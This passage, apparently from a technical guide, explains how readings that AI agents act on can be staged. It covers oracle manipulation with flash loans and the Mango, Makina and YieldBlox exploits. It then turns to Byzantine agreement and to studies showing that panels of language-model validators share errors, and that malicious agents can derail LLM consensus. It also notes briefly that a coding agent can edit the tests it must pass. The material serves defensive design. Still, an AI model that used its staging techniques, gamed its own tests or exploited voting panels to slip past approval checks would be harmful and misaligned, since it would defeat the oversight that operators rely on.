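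On a blockchain, an attacker can often use a contract to buy, borrow against the inflated price and sell again within one transaction, so nobody else can trade in between. The attacker doesn't need to own $828,000, because they can borrow it with a *flash loan*. This requires no collateral, because if the borrower doesn't repay the loan before the transaction ends, the whole transaction fails and the loan never takes effect.

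Suppose a lending service reads its ETH price from this pool and requires collateral worth 150% of each loan, as in an example from *ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022). It normally lends $1,333 per ETH. At the doubled price it lends $2,667, which is $667 more than the ETH is worth, so the attacker gains by not repaying. Depositing eight ETH recovers the $5,000 in fees. If other traders could step in, the attacker would need to deposit about 364 ETH to break even.

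Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give the general formulas. To multiply the price by *r* in a pool that holds *y* dollars, an attacker has to pay in

*y*(√*r* − 1)

and, if others trade the price back, loses

*y*(√*r* + 1/√*r* − 2).

Dividing the price by *r* causes the same loss. The loss grows in proportion to the pool's depth, and it shrinks much faster than the price move does. In the example pool, raising the price by 10% costs about $4,500, and raising it by 1% costs about $50. A service that pays out large sums on small price changes, such as an exchange that allows bets of 20 times the deposit, therefore needs a much deeper market behind its price than a lender does.

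### Averages and medians

A lender can make staging more expensive by using an average price over time instead of the current price. To calculate this *time-weighted average price*, a contract keeps a running total of each price multiplied by how long it lasted. The lender subtracts an earlier total from the latest one and divides by the time between them. In the usual design, only the price at the end of each block counts. A trade that the attacker reverses within the same transaction therefore doesn't affect the average, so the attacker can't use a flash loan to manipulate it.

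Suppose the lender averages the price over 150 blocks, which takes 30 minutes on Ethereum. To double the average in a single block, the attacker must raise the price to *m* times its normal level, where (149 + *m*)/150 = 2, so *m* = 151. By the formulas above, the attacker must pay in about $22.6 million and loses about $20.7 million once other traders correct the price. The same doubling cost $5,000 without the average.

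The calculation assumes that other traders can correct the price. Werner and colleagues note that whoever produces a block chooses the order of its transactions. Someone who produces two blocks in a row can set the false price at the end of the first and reverse it at the start of the second, before other traders can correct it. The attacker still needs $22.6 million for a few seconds, but loses only the fees, at most about $135,000. Holding the false price for ten blocks reduces the capital needed to $6 million, because the price then has to reach only 16 times its normal level.

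The risk depends on how often one party gets such a run. A company that produces 20% of Ethereum's blocks, assigned at random, will produce two in a row about 288 times a day. It will produce eleven in a row, enough to hold the price for ten blocks and then reverse it, only about once in 19 years. Park and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can collude with block producers to lower the cost of manipulating even long averages.

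A median, the middle value of the window, is a better defence against an attacker who controls only a short run of blocks. One extreme price hardly affects it, however high, so the attacker has to hold the false price for about half of the 150 blocks, and controlling two is not enough. Without control of any blocks, doubling the median costs about $243,000 for each of 75 blocks, or $18 million in total, which is close to the cost of doubling the average. The median is weaker against small moves. Raising it by 10% costs about $340,000, half as much as raising the average by the same amount, because the attacker has to distort only half of the blocks.

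Both methods make honest users wait for the right price. If ETH suddenly falls by 20%, a 150-block average will have fallen only 10% after 15 minutes. Meanwhile, people can borrow too much against their ETH, and the lender is slow to sell the collateral behind bad loans. A shorter window reduces the delay but makes staging cheaper. Park and colleagues say an overly short window was the main cause of an attack on the lender Inverse Finance in April 2022.

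*Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measured the delays on prices from 2022 and 2023, using a 25-block window and taking the price on the exchange Binance as the true one. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation.

| Method | Delay behind Binance | Average error | Gas used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-weighted average | 1,049 s | $4.65 | 199,474 |
| Exact median | 983 s | $4.74 | 357,909 |
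| Ormer's estimated median | 1,162 s | $4.87 | 169,062 |
| Ormer with delay correction | 532 s | $3.94 | 284,317 |
| Chainlink, which gathers prices off the chain | 249 s | $3.34 | Not measured |

The exact median uses about 80% more gas than the average because the contract has to store every price in the window. At the prices Bai and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper, that is roughly $107 against $60, though Ethereum's fees have often been much lower since. Their method, Ormer, avoids storing every price by updating five markers that approximate the distribution of prices. An AI agent that calculates off-chain pays almost nothing for either method, so its main drawback is the delay.

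Ormer's corrected version halves the delay by extrapolating from the difference between the median of the full window and the median of a window half as long. This appears to give up some protection, because under the published formula, an attacker who doubled the shorter window's median while the full window's median stayed the same would triple the reported price.

Using several pools helps only if the formula gives little weight to the shallow ones. Suppose a second pool holds $20,000 and nobody trades between the two in time to even out their prices. If the oracle takes a plain average of the two pools, an attacker can double the oracle's price for about $6,200 by tripling the price in the small pool. Weighting each pool by its size raises the cost to about $164,000, because the small pool's price has to rise about a hundredfold. A size-weighted median raises it to $243,000, because the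 attacker has to move the large pool. Müller and colleagues prove that weighting by size is the best choice for a median against distortions of any size, but that for an average it is reliably best only against small ones. If traders even out the prices immediately, the formula makes no difference and only the total depth matters.

These results apply to constant-product pools and assume that the depth stays constant. Many newer pools concentrate their money around the current price, so the cost has to be calculated from how that money is actually distributed. Depth can also disappear, as one of the following cases shows.

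### Mango Markets: a true price and no false statement

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a blockchain trading and lending service. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to inflate the price of Mango's token, MNGO. He then borrowed other people's cryptocurrency against contracts whose value rose with that price. The price feed correctly reported what MNGO was trading for, but a lender needed to know that the price would collapse once Eisenberg stopped buying, and the feed couldn't show that.

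In 2024, a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, partly because of where the case was tried. Prosecutors had argued that it belonged in New York because a vendor's staff in Manhattan had helped detect the trades and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw tokens. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), the judge found that neither event was an essential part of the crime.

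The other reason is directly relevant to staged state. Fraud requires a false statement, and the judge found that Eisenberg had not made one, because Mango's software valued his collateral automatically. Mango also had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button meant promising to repay.

The ruling did not make it legal to stage a price. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged his trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, not by what Mango's code allowed. Prosecutors have appealed, arguing in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 that borrowing ordinarily means intending to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral.

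Until the courts settle the matter, a designer shouldn't assume that the law will deter someone who stages a state and says nothing. It may help to ask for a statement as well. A retailer could require customers to confirm that a cheaper offer is genuine and that they have no connection with the seller. The agent still shouldn't treat that confirmation as evidence, but a customer who arranged the listing would have to lie to give it.

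### Makina: an accurate balance for one transaction

Makina manages pooled investments and issues a token called DUSD, whose share price is the value of the investments divided by the number of tokens. On 20 January 2026, an attacker used flash loans to raise that share price from about $1.01 to $1.33. CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* traces the steps:

1. The attacker borrowed about $280 million in USDC and spent $10 million of it on 9.2 million DUSD in a pool that took its exchange rate from Makina's share price.
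2. The attacker put much of the rest into other pools, whose balances Makina used to value one of its investments.
3. The attacker triggered Makina's accounting. It read the swollen balances and added $16.3 million to the recorded value of the investments, which had been $51.6 million.
4. The attacker sold the DUSD for $12.8 million, withdrew the money from the other pools and triggered the accounting again, which brought the share price back down.

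The attacker repeated this until the first pool had no USDC left. The loss was 1,299 ETH, worth about $4.13 million.

Every balance that Makina read was correct, since the pools did hold that money at that moment. Makina also used a hash tree, like the ones in PCM and light clients, to ensure that its accounting ran only pre-approved instructions, and those instructions ran as approved. The mistake was to treat a balance that anyone could raise for a few seconds as a measure of lasting value. If the exchange rate had used a share price from an earlier block, the attacker could not have completed the scheme with a flash loan, because the loan had to end before the new price took effect.

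Six audits had not prevented the attack. As with Ostium, at least one audit did not cover the weakness. Rekt's *MAKINA* (2026) reports that this audit's scope document explicitly excluded losses from manipulated oracle prices and pools.

### YieldBlox: a market with no one in it

A month later, an attacker staged a price with a trade of about five dollars. YieldBlox ran a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain that accepted USTRY, a token representing US Treasury debt, as collateral. The pool got USTRY's price from Reflector, an oracle that averages recent trades on Stellar's exchange and gives larger trades more weight.

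The only market maker in USTRY, a trader who normally stands ready to buy and sell, had withdrawn. Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar* reports that trading had fallen below one dollar an hour. On 22 February 2026, the attacker offered USTRY for sale from one account and used another to buy 0.05 USTRY at about $106.70 per token, according to the security firm Halborn. Since this was the only trade in Reflector's five-minute window, it alone set the average, and the price Reflector reported rose from $1.05 to about $106.

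The attacker then borrowed everything in the pool, about 61 million of Stellar's XLM tokens and $1 million in USDC, together worth $10.2 million. The five dollars went to the attacker's other account, so staging the price cost little more than transaction fees.

YieldBlox had a range check, which rejected any price more than 10% away from the previous one. According to Blockaid's *73% Quarantined*, it failed because the false price lasted for two consecutive updates and the check compared the second only with the first. The difference was zero, so the price passed. A range check needs a reference that the attacker can't move at the same time, such as the average over the past week or the value of the Treasury debt behind the token.

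Reflector maintained that it had "quoted correct prices", and Halborn agrees that the oracle worked as designed. BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026) attributes the loss to the pool operator's configuration rather than to the lending software. That seems right. Reflector accurately reported the price at which USTRY had last traded, but the operator needed to know what it could sell the collateral for, which can't be inferred from one trade in an empty market. An operator can guard against this by refusing any price based on too few trades, too few traders or too little money on offer.

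Stellar's largest validators froze about 48 million of the stolen XLM, worth $7.3 million. The software's developer, Script3, promised to compensate depositors for the rest, according to QuillAudits, but most agents would have neither remedy.

### Drying a field to sell more carbon credits

Physical measurements can be staged in the same way. Some carbon markets pay landowners for storing carbon in soil, and one cheap way to estimate the carbon is to shine light on the soil and analyse the reflection. Moisture changes the reflection, and dry soil usually looks richer in carbon than it is. A landowner who dries the site before the measurement can sell credits for carbon that isn't there, even if the instruments work properly and the oracle relays the reading accurately.

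*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the soil case with Mango, which it describes as the corruption of a reported value. The contrast seems too sharp, because Mango's feed also relayed a real quantity that someone had altered. But the soil case does raise a new difficulty. Drying affects every sensor on the site at once, so taking the median doesn't help, because there is no majority of unaffected readings.

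Different kinds of sensors can still reveal the drying if they respond to it by different amounts. Song and colleagues model the reading of sensor *i* as

*Yᵢ* = θ + *αᵢs* + noise,

where θ is the true carbon, *s* is the amount of drying and *αᵢ* is how strongly that sensor reacts to drying. Suppose sensor A has an *α* of 1 and sensor B has an *α* of 0.2. They read 30 and 22 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil. If there is no noise, the difference of 8 must equal 0.8*s*, so *s* is 10 and the true carbon is 20. If both sensors had an *α* of 1, both would read 30, exactly as they would in an undisturbed field with 30 grams.

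Song and colleagues prove that if all the sensors react equally, no payment rule that uses only their reports can deter the drying without also penalising landowners for having more carbon. Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't change this. They also prove that if the sensors react differently, a rule can estimate the carbon and the drying together and make honesty the landowner's best choice, as long as the people reporting the readings don't collude.

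The test used eight prediction models as stand-ins for different sensors, with data from 37,280 European soil samples. In simulations, seven ordinary ways of combining the readings overstated the carbon by 31% to 57% when the drying was strongest. The joint estimate was off by 1.3% on average.

Removing that bias made individual estimates much less accurate. On honest sites, the typical error was 57%, compared with 24% for the best ordinary method. Those errors should mostly cancel out over many fields, but they would matter to a single landowner. The method also missed most individual cheats. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 7.7% of landowners who inflated the reading by a fifth and 29.4% of those who doubled it.

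A buyer could instead use the more accurate method and require a deposit that landowners lose if the test flags them. The deposit has to be large because the test catches so few cheaters. For a typical hectare, deterring a landowner who could gain $483 by cheating takes a deposit of at least $17,785, about four times what an honest landowner earns from the measurement.

The evidence also has gaps. Song and colleagues simulated the effect of moisture using known properties of water, because no open dataset contains the same soils measured wet and dry. A landowner might also find a treatment that affects all the sensors almost equally. A moisture sensor outside the landowner's control, or a visit on an unannounced date, would probably guard against staging better than a more sophisticated formula.

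The idea is also useful outside soil. A designer can look for a second quantity that changes when the fact is real but not when someone stages it. A real rise in the price of ETH shows up on every exchange, and real demand for a web service brings new orders as well as traffic.

### Comparing the cost of staging with the payout

The cases suggest a test for any reading that somebody else can influence. The designer estimates what it would cost to keep the state false for long enough to trigger the action, and compares this with the value of what the agent would release. Müller and colleagues write the condition as Cost(*r*, τ) ≫ *B*(*r*, τ), where *r* is how far the attacker has to distort the reading, τ is how long the distortion has to last, and *B* is the most that anyone could gain from it. They leave exact costs over many blocks to future work, so in practice both sides are estimates,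 and the cost should exceed the gain by a wide margin. The test covers only whether the reading is safe to act on, not whether checking it is worth the expense.

The table applies it to several of the examples. The two lending rows assume that the attacker deposits 1,000 ETH as collateral.

| Reading | How long it must be false | Cheapest way to stage it | Attacker's gain before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
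| A marketplace price for a kettle | Until the agent opens the page | A free listing | $100 |
| The current price in the ETH pool | Part of one transaction | About $5,000 in fees | $667,000 |
| The 150-block average from that pool | One block | $20.7 million, or about $135,000 for someone who produces two blocks in a row | $667,000 |
| The USTRY price | Two updates | A five-dollar trade with oneself | $10.2 million |

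Only the 150-block average passes, and only against an attacker who doesn't control consecutive blocks. If the lender is worried about block producers, it can cap total borrowing against ETH across all customers. A cap for each customer would not be enough, because an attacker can open many accounts.

A designer can easily overestimate what an attack would cost and underestimate what the attacker would gain. The designer should use the depth of the market at the time of the reading, since a figure from last month would have made USTRY look safer than it was. The estimate should also allow for an attacker who borrows money and may be on both sides of a trade. If five lenders rely on the same pool, an attacker can pay once to move the price and then borrow from all five.

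Few readings outside finance come with a formula for what it would cost to stage them, but a rough estimate is often enough. If an agent adds paid servers whenever traffic is high, a competitor could run up the bill by flooding the website for one minute, which is cheap. Keeping the flood going for an hour costs more and gives someone time to notice. Staging can also take almost no effort, as when a coding agent can edit the tests it has to pass.

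When a reading fails the test, the agent can release less, require the state to last longer or read it at an unpredictable time. It can also switch to a reading that is harder to stage. For the kettle, the retailer could match prices only from a short list of large competitors. A customer can post a false marketplace listing for free, but can't easily get a national chain to cut its price to $20.

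## Combining several sources when some may be faulty

An agent can avoid depending on one source by asking several and combining their answers. Suppose the refund agent asks the order database, the payment processor and the company's bank whether anyone has already refunded order 81. If at most one of the three is wrong, the agent can rely on the answer that at least two of them give.

The task gets harder when several agents must all take the same action. Suppose the retailer runs payment agents in several countries and wants all of them to freeze refunds when it detects fraud. A faulty agent can tell one agent to freeze refunds and another to continue them. Computer scientists have studied this problem since about 1980 and have worked out how many participants a group needs, how long its members must exchange messages, and what they can conclude once they agree.

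### The Byzantine agreement problem

In Byzantine agreement, *n* participants exchange messages and each reaches a decision, although up to *f* of them may have Byzantine faults. A solution has to guarantee three properties:

- *Termination*: every honest participant eventually decides.
- *Agreement*: no two honest participants decide differently.
- *Validity*: the decision is acceptable, given what the honest participants proposed.

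"Honest" means only that a participant follows the procedure. Without a validity condition, the participants could satisfy the other two properties by always deciding "no".

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), described a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. Three participants cannot manage this if one of them may lie and the messages carry no signatures. Let agent A tell agents B and C whether to freeze refunds, and let B and C compare notes afterwards:

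| | A is honest, C is faulty | A is faulty, C is honest |
|---|---|---|
| A tells B | "Freeze" | "Freeze" |
| A tells C | "Freeze" | "Continue" |
| C tells B that A's order was | "Continue" (a lie) | "Continue" (the truth) |
| B has to | Freeze, because A is honest | Freeze, because it can't tell the two cases apart |

When A is faulty, C is in the same position as B. A told C to continue, and B reports that A's order was to freeze. By the same reasoning, C has to continue. B therefore freezes refunds and C doesn't, even though both are honest.

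A fourth agent, D, solves the problem. Each of the three agents under A passes on what A told it, then follows the majority. If A is honest and C lies, B has two reports of "freeze" and one of "continue", so it freezes. If A is the liar, then B, C and D all have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* faulty ones. The proof reduces larger groups to the group of three. If 3*f* participants could tolerate *f* faults, three agents could each simulate a third of them. One faulty agent would then control only *f* of the simulated participants, so the three agents could tolerate one fault, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like the one in the table, since equally plausible ones have been wrong. Pease, Shostak and Lamport prove this result rigorously in *Reaching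 Agreement in the Presence of Faults*.

Lamport and colleagues show that the same bound applies even if agreement need only be approximate, for example, if the lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another.

### Signatures, delays and the number of messages

If A signs its orders, C can no longer invent one. If A signs both "freeze" and "continue", B and C can show each other the two orders, see that A is faulty and fall back on a default. With signatures and a known limit on how long messages take, one sender can broadcast a value reliably however many of the others are faulty. Dolev and Strong proved that tolerating *f* faulty participants this way takes *f* + 1 rounds of messages (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019).

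In their method, a participant accepts a value in round *r* only if *r* different participants have signed it, then adds its own signature and passes the value on. A value that arrives in the last round carries *f* + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is honest and has already sent the value to everyone. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, also proved that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer than *f* + 1 rounds, whatever information the participants exchange.

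Signatures help less when each participant has its own reading and the group must follow the honest participants. A faulty participant can sign a false reading with its own key. If half the group signs "refunded" and the other half signs "not refunded", the signatures don't show which half is lying. The group therefore needs an honest majority, which means at least 2*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* faulty ones.

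These results assume that a participant can tell when a message is overdue. If messages can take any length of time, no deterministic method can guarantee a decision, even if the only possible fault is that one participant crashes. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this. The difficulty arises because the other participants can't tell a crashed participant from a slow one. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual ways around it. The participants can make random choices, or they can assume that delays will eventually become bounded, even if nobody knows when.

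Under that second assumption, a group needs 3*f* + 1 participants again, even with signatures. A participant can wait for only *n* − *f* answers, because *f* participants may never reply. But the missing participants may be honest and slow, so all *f* faulty ones may be among those that answered. In that case, honest answers outnumber false ones only if *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*. Civit and colleagues prove that smaller groups can guarantee only a trivial kind of validity, under which some fixed value is acceptable whatever the participants proposed.

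Agreement also takes many messages. In *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*, Dolev and Reischuk found that the number a reliable broadcast needs in the worst case grows with the square of *f*. About 40 years later, *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) extended this to every nontrivial agreement problem, with a minimum of *f*²/32 messages. For a blockchain that tolerates 3,000 faulty nodes, that is at least 281,250 messages. For a retailer with ten agents, the bound is negligible, and waiting for slow answers is a bigger problem. Typical cases can also take far fewer messages than the worst case. *Make Every Word Count* (Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman, 2022) gives a broadcast method in which the amount of communication depends on how many participants actually fail.

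Most retailers can avoid all this by having one program decide and the other agents follow its decisions. The system then depends on that program, which is reasonable if the retailer controls and protects it. A Byzantine protocol is useful mainly when the participants can't agree on a single party to decide, as on a blockchain, or when one compromised machine could do too much damage.

### Agreement doesn't make a decision true

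Agreement ensures that the honest participants reach the same decision. Whether that decision matches the world depends on the validity condition, and the common validity conditions mostly refer to what the participants proposed. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to keep a small number of traitors from bringing about a bad plan, but deliberately left "bad plan" undefined.

The table compares four conditions in a case where every honest participant has the same false reading.

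| Condition | What it requires | Effect of a shared false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | If all participants are honest and propose the same value, the group decides that value | The group must decide the false value if nobody is faulty |
| Strong validity | If all honest participants propose the same value, the group decides that value | The group must decide the false value |
| Convex-hull validity | A numeric decision lies within the range of the honest proposals | The group must decide the false value |
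| External validity | The decision passes a check fixed in advance | The group can't decide the false value if the check detects it |

Strong validity is usually desirable because it stops a few liars from overruling the honest agents. But if all the honest agents have read the same corrupted copy of the order database, strong validity requires the group to adopt the error.

External validity, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many participants support a value. Cohen and colleagues define it with a true-or-false test that each participant can compute locally. It works as long as at least one participant is honest, since an honest participant never accepts a value that fails the test. Blockchain nodes apply such a test when they reject a transaction that spends the same money twice, even if most of the messages they receive support the transaction.

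The protection depends on what the test checks. Cohen and colleagues mention a test that accepts any value signed by *n* − *f* participants, which is useful inside a protocol but only counts supporters again. A test that checked only whether an authorised key had signed a price would have accepted Ostium's false Bitcoin price. For the refund, a better test would look for an approval record that covers order 81 and an amount of at least $120, and would verify the record's inclusion proof against a signed root.

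All the participants also have to get the same result from the test, as blockchain nodes do when they run a contract. Evidence that is the same for every participant, such as a signed record or a document with a known hash, therefore suits a group better than a live lookup. The program that pays the refund should still check for earlier refunds itself.

No program can test whether a kettle arrived broken. Groups that must settle such questions need another method, such as a vote of token holders, but the voters can agree on a wrong answer.

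### Why a median resists a few liars

A single agent that reads several sources only needs a rule for combining their answers. It doesn't need a Byzantine protocol, because it has no other agents to agree with. If at most *f* sources are faulty, *f* + 1 matching answers about a yes-or-no fact must include at least one from a source that isn't. With 2*f* + 1 sources, the agent can still collect *f* + 1 matching answers when *f* sources lie or stay silent. KelpDAO's bridge relied on one verifier, so it couldn't tolerate any faults.

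When sources report numbers and up to *f* of them may be faulty, the agent can take the median of 2*f* + 1 reports. Suppose five services report the price of ETH and up to two may be faulty. The three working services report $1,995, $2,000 and $2,010, and the two faulty ones both report $9,000. The average is $4,801, but the median is $2,010, which a working service reported.

When only two of five sources are lying, the median report always falls within the range of the honest ones. The median has two reports on either side of it. If it were higher than every honest report, it and the two reports above it would all have to come from liars, which would take three liars. The same argument rules out a median below every honest report. With 2*f* + 1 reports, the median has *f* on each side, so pushing it outside the honest range would take *f* + 1 liars.

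The liars can still move the price within the range of the honest reports. In the example, they moved it from $2,000 to $2,010. If the honest services had reported $1,900, $2,000 and $2,100, two liars could have moved it to $1,900 or $2,100. On an exchange that allows bets of 20 times the deposit, that 5% change could wipe out a trader's whole deposit.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the honest range contains the true price. Suppose all five services are honest, but three of them copy their price from the same data vendor, which wrongly shows $1,000. The reports are then $1,000, $1,000, $1,000, $1,995 and $2,010. The median is $1,000, which is within the range of honest reports but wrong.

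The agent would do better to count the vendor only once. That leaves three reports, $1,000, $1,995 and $2,010, with a median of $1,995. A designer should therefore find out where each service gets its data before deciding how many faults the group can tolerate. Services that fail at the same moments, or that report identical prices to the last decimal, probably share a source.

For the same reason, if the retailer's order database gets its refund records only from the payment processor, both can be missing the same refund, and a majority vote would then go against the bank's record.

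### Honest validators that make the same mistake

Some designers have a group of AI models approve risky actions by vote. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) examines what happens when these models follow the voting procedure perfectly but misjudge the request. In its example, an operator asks to give a read-only service account the power to write to a live system. Several models read the same evidence, sign on time and approve the request, although the change breaks a rule about separating systems. The usual theory doesn't cover this failure, because it assumes that every participant outside the faulty group judges correctly.

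He and Yu prove that no rule based only on votes and identities can exclude such an outcome, because the same signed votes could occur whether or not the request is acceptable, and the rule has to treat both cases alike. A guarantee requires something more, such as a reliable check, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest validators will approve a bad request.

They work out thresholds for the last option. Let *q* be the number of signatures required, *f* the number of malicious validators, *e* the largest number of honest validators that might approve the same bad request, and *u* the largest number of honest validators that might fail to approve a good one. The table applies their three conditions to a textbook arrangement with *n* = 10, *f* = 3 and *q* = 7.

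| Condition | Purpose | With 10 validators |
|---|---|---|
| *q* > *f* + *e* | A bad request can't collect enough signatures | Holds only if *e* is at most 3 |
| 2*q* − *n* > *f* | Two conflicting decisions can't both pass | Holds, since 4 > 3 |
| *q* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u* | A good request can still pass | Holds only if *u* is 0 |

Four mistaken approvals by honest validators, together with the three malicious validators' signatures, are therefore enough to reach the required seven. Requiring eight signatures would prevent this, but the three malicious validators could then block every request by refusing to sign. Twelve validators with a threshold of eight would tolerate four mistaken approvals and one mistaken refusal, as long as the two extra validators didn't add to the mistakes.

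How often four out of seven honest validators err together depends on how their errors are related. Suppose each one wrongly approves 10% of bad requests. If their errors are independent, at least four of the seven will approve the same bad request about 0.3% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the rate is 10%. Adding more copies of the same model can't reduce that rate, as He and Yu also prove. If something misleads all the copies and there are enough of them to reach the threshold, the bad request passes.

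The mathematics is simple, but finding *e* and *u* is difficult, and He and Yu haven't measured them. In their invented example, seven copies of one model can't meet all three conditions with any threshold, while seven validators from three model families can with a threshold of five. They note that an average from routine requests doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for requests the models get wrong. They also point out that shared evidence can matter more than the choice of models. Ten different models that all read the customer's comment on the support ticket are still relying on one source.

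### How often models share mistakes

Several studies have measured how often different models make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that better models won't solve the problem by themselves.

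On questions about Colombian law, the overlap was larger. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

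Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel really contains. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the effective number of votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

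The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. By this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

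These sentence pairs are often ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Mathematics is a cleaner test. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have got any of those right. A few of the 17 may be faulty problems, and with so few cases the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

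Chen also shows that comparing models two at a time isn't enough to predict how often they all fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two are wrong together on a quarter. All three could then be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. In Chen's data, the estimate based on pairs was that all the models would fail together 2.1% of the time, less than half the actual rate. A designer has to count these failures directly to know how often a whole panel fails.

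Choosing models from different companies is the usual remedy, and it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the rate at which both accept one is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

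The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula helps explain why. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate reduces that share to 4.2%. It is therefore often better to choose a more accurate checker than one that differs more from the first model.

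Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The designer asks each model about a claim and its opposite in separate questions. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so the share of cases in which two models both do this is a lower bound on how often they err together. The test misses models that are consistently wrong, for example by accepting that an approval exists and rejecting that it doesn't, when there is none.

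A model's confidence doesn't reliably identify these cases either. In a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some shared wrong answers that each model gave consistently when asked again.

Panels still have uses. Kohli notes that earlier work found panels of varied models better than the average single judge, and Chen found that a mixed group did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality. But all these studies tested what models know or can work out, while the refund depends on facts that no model knows in advance. Models that read the same correct record should usually agree and be right, and a varied panel has no advantage over a single model when the record is false. The money for asking another model is probably better spent on access to a second record.

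### Whether language models can reach agreement at all

Language models that discuss a question may also fail to settle on an answer. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (March 2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any outcome. In every round, the agents announced a number with a short justification, read the others' messages and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

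Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without faulty agents succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Merely mentioning in the instructions that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added between one and four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one made the success rate collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely settled on a wrong number. For a payment system, a timeout is usually safer than a false decision, but it lets one bad participant stop the work.

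When no agents are faulty, an ordinary program could do the same task in one round by having every agent announce its number and adopt the lowest. The results therefore show that these models are bad at improvising a procedure, not that the problem is hard. Both models are small and from one family, and stronger models would probably do better. The malicious agents may also have been easier to handle than real attackers, since they followed a single strategy and had to send everyone the same message.

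*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, June 2026) added part of a classical algorithm to such a group. The study ran 15 honest agents on an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, alongside a varying number of malicious ones. Before each honest agent saw the others' numbers, a program removed the *f* highest and the *f* lowest. The median works on the same principle, since it is the value left after removing *f* reports from each end of 2*f* + 1.

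The filter raised the success rate to nearly 100%. In one set of ten trials with two malicious agents, the rate rose from 10% to 100%. Giving unfiltered groups more rounds didn't help; those with six malicious agents never succeeded in 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The operator doesn't need to know the exact number of malicious agents. Groups using a filter set for six still succeeded in every trial when there were only four, two or none.

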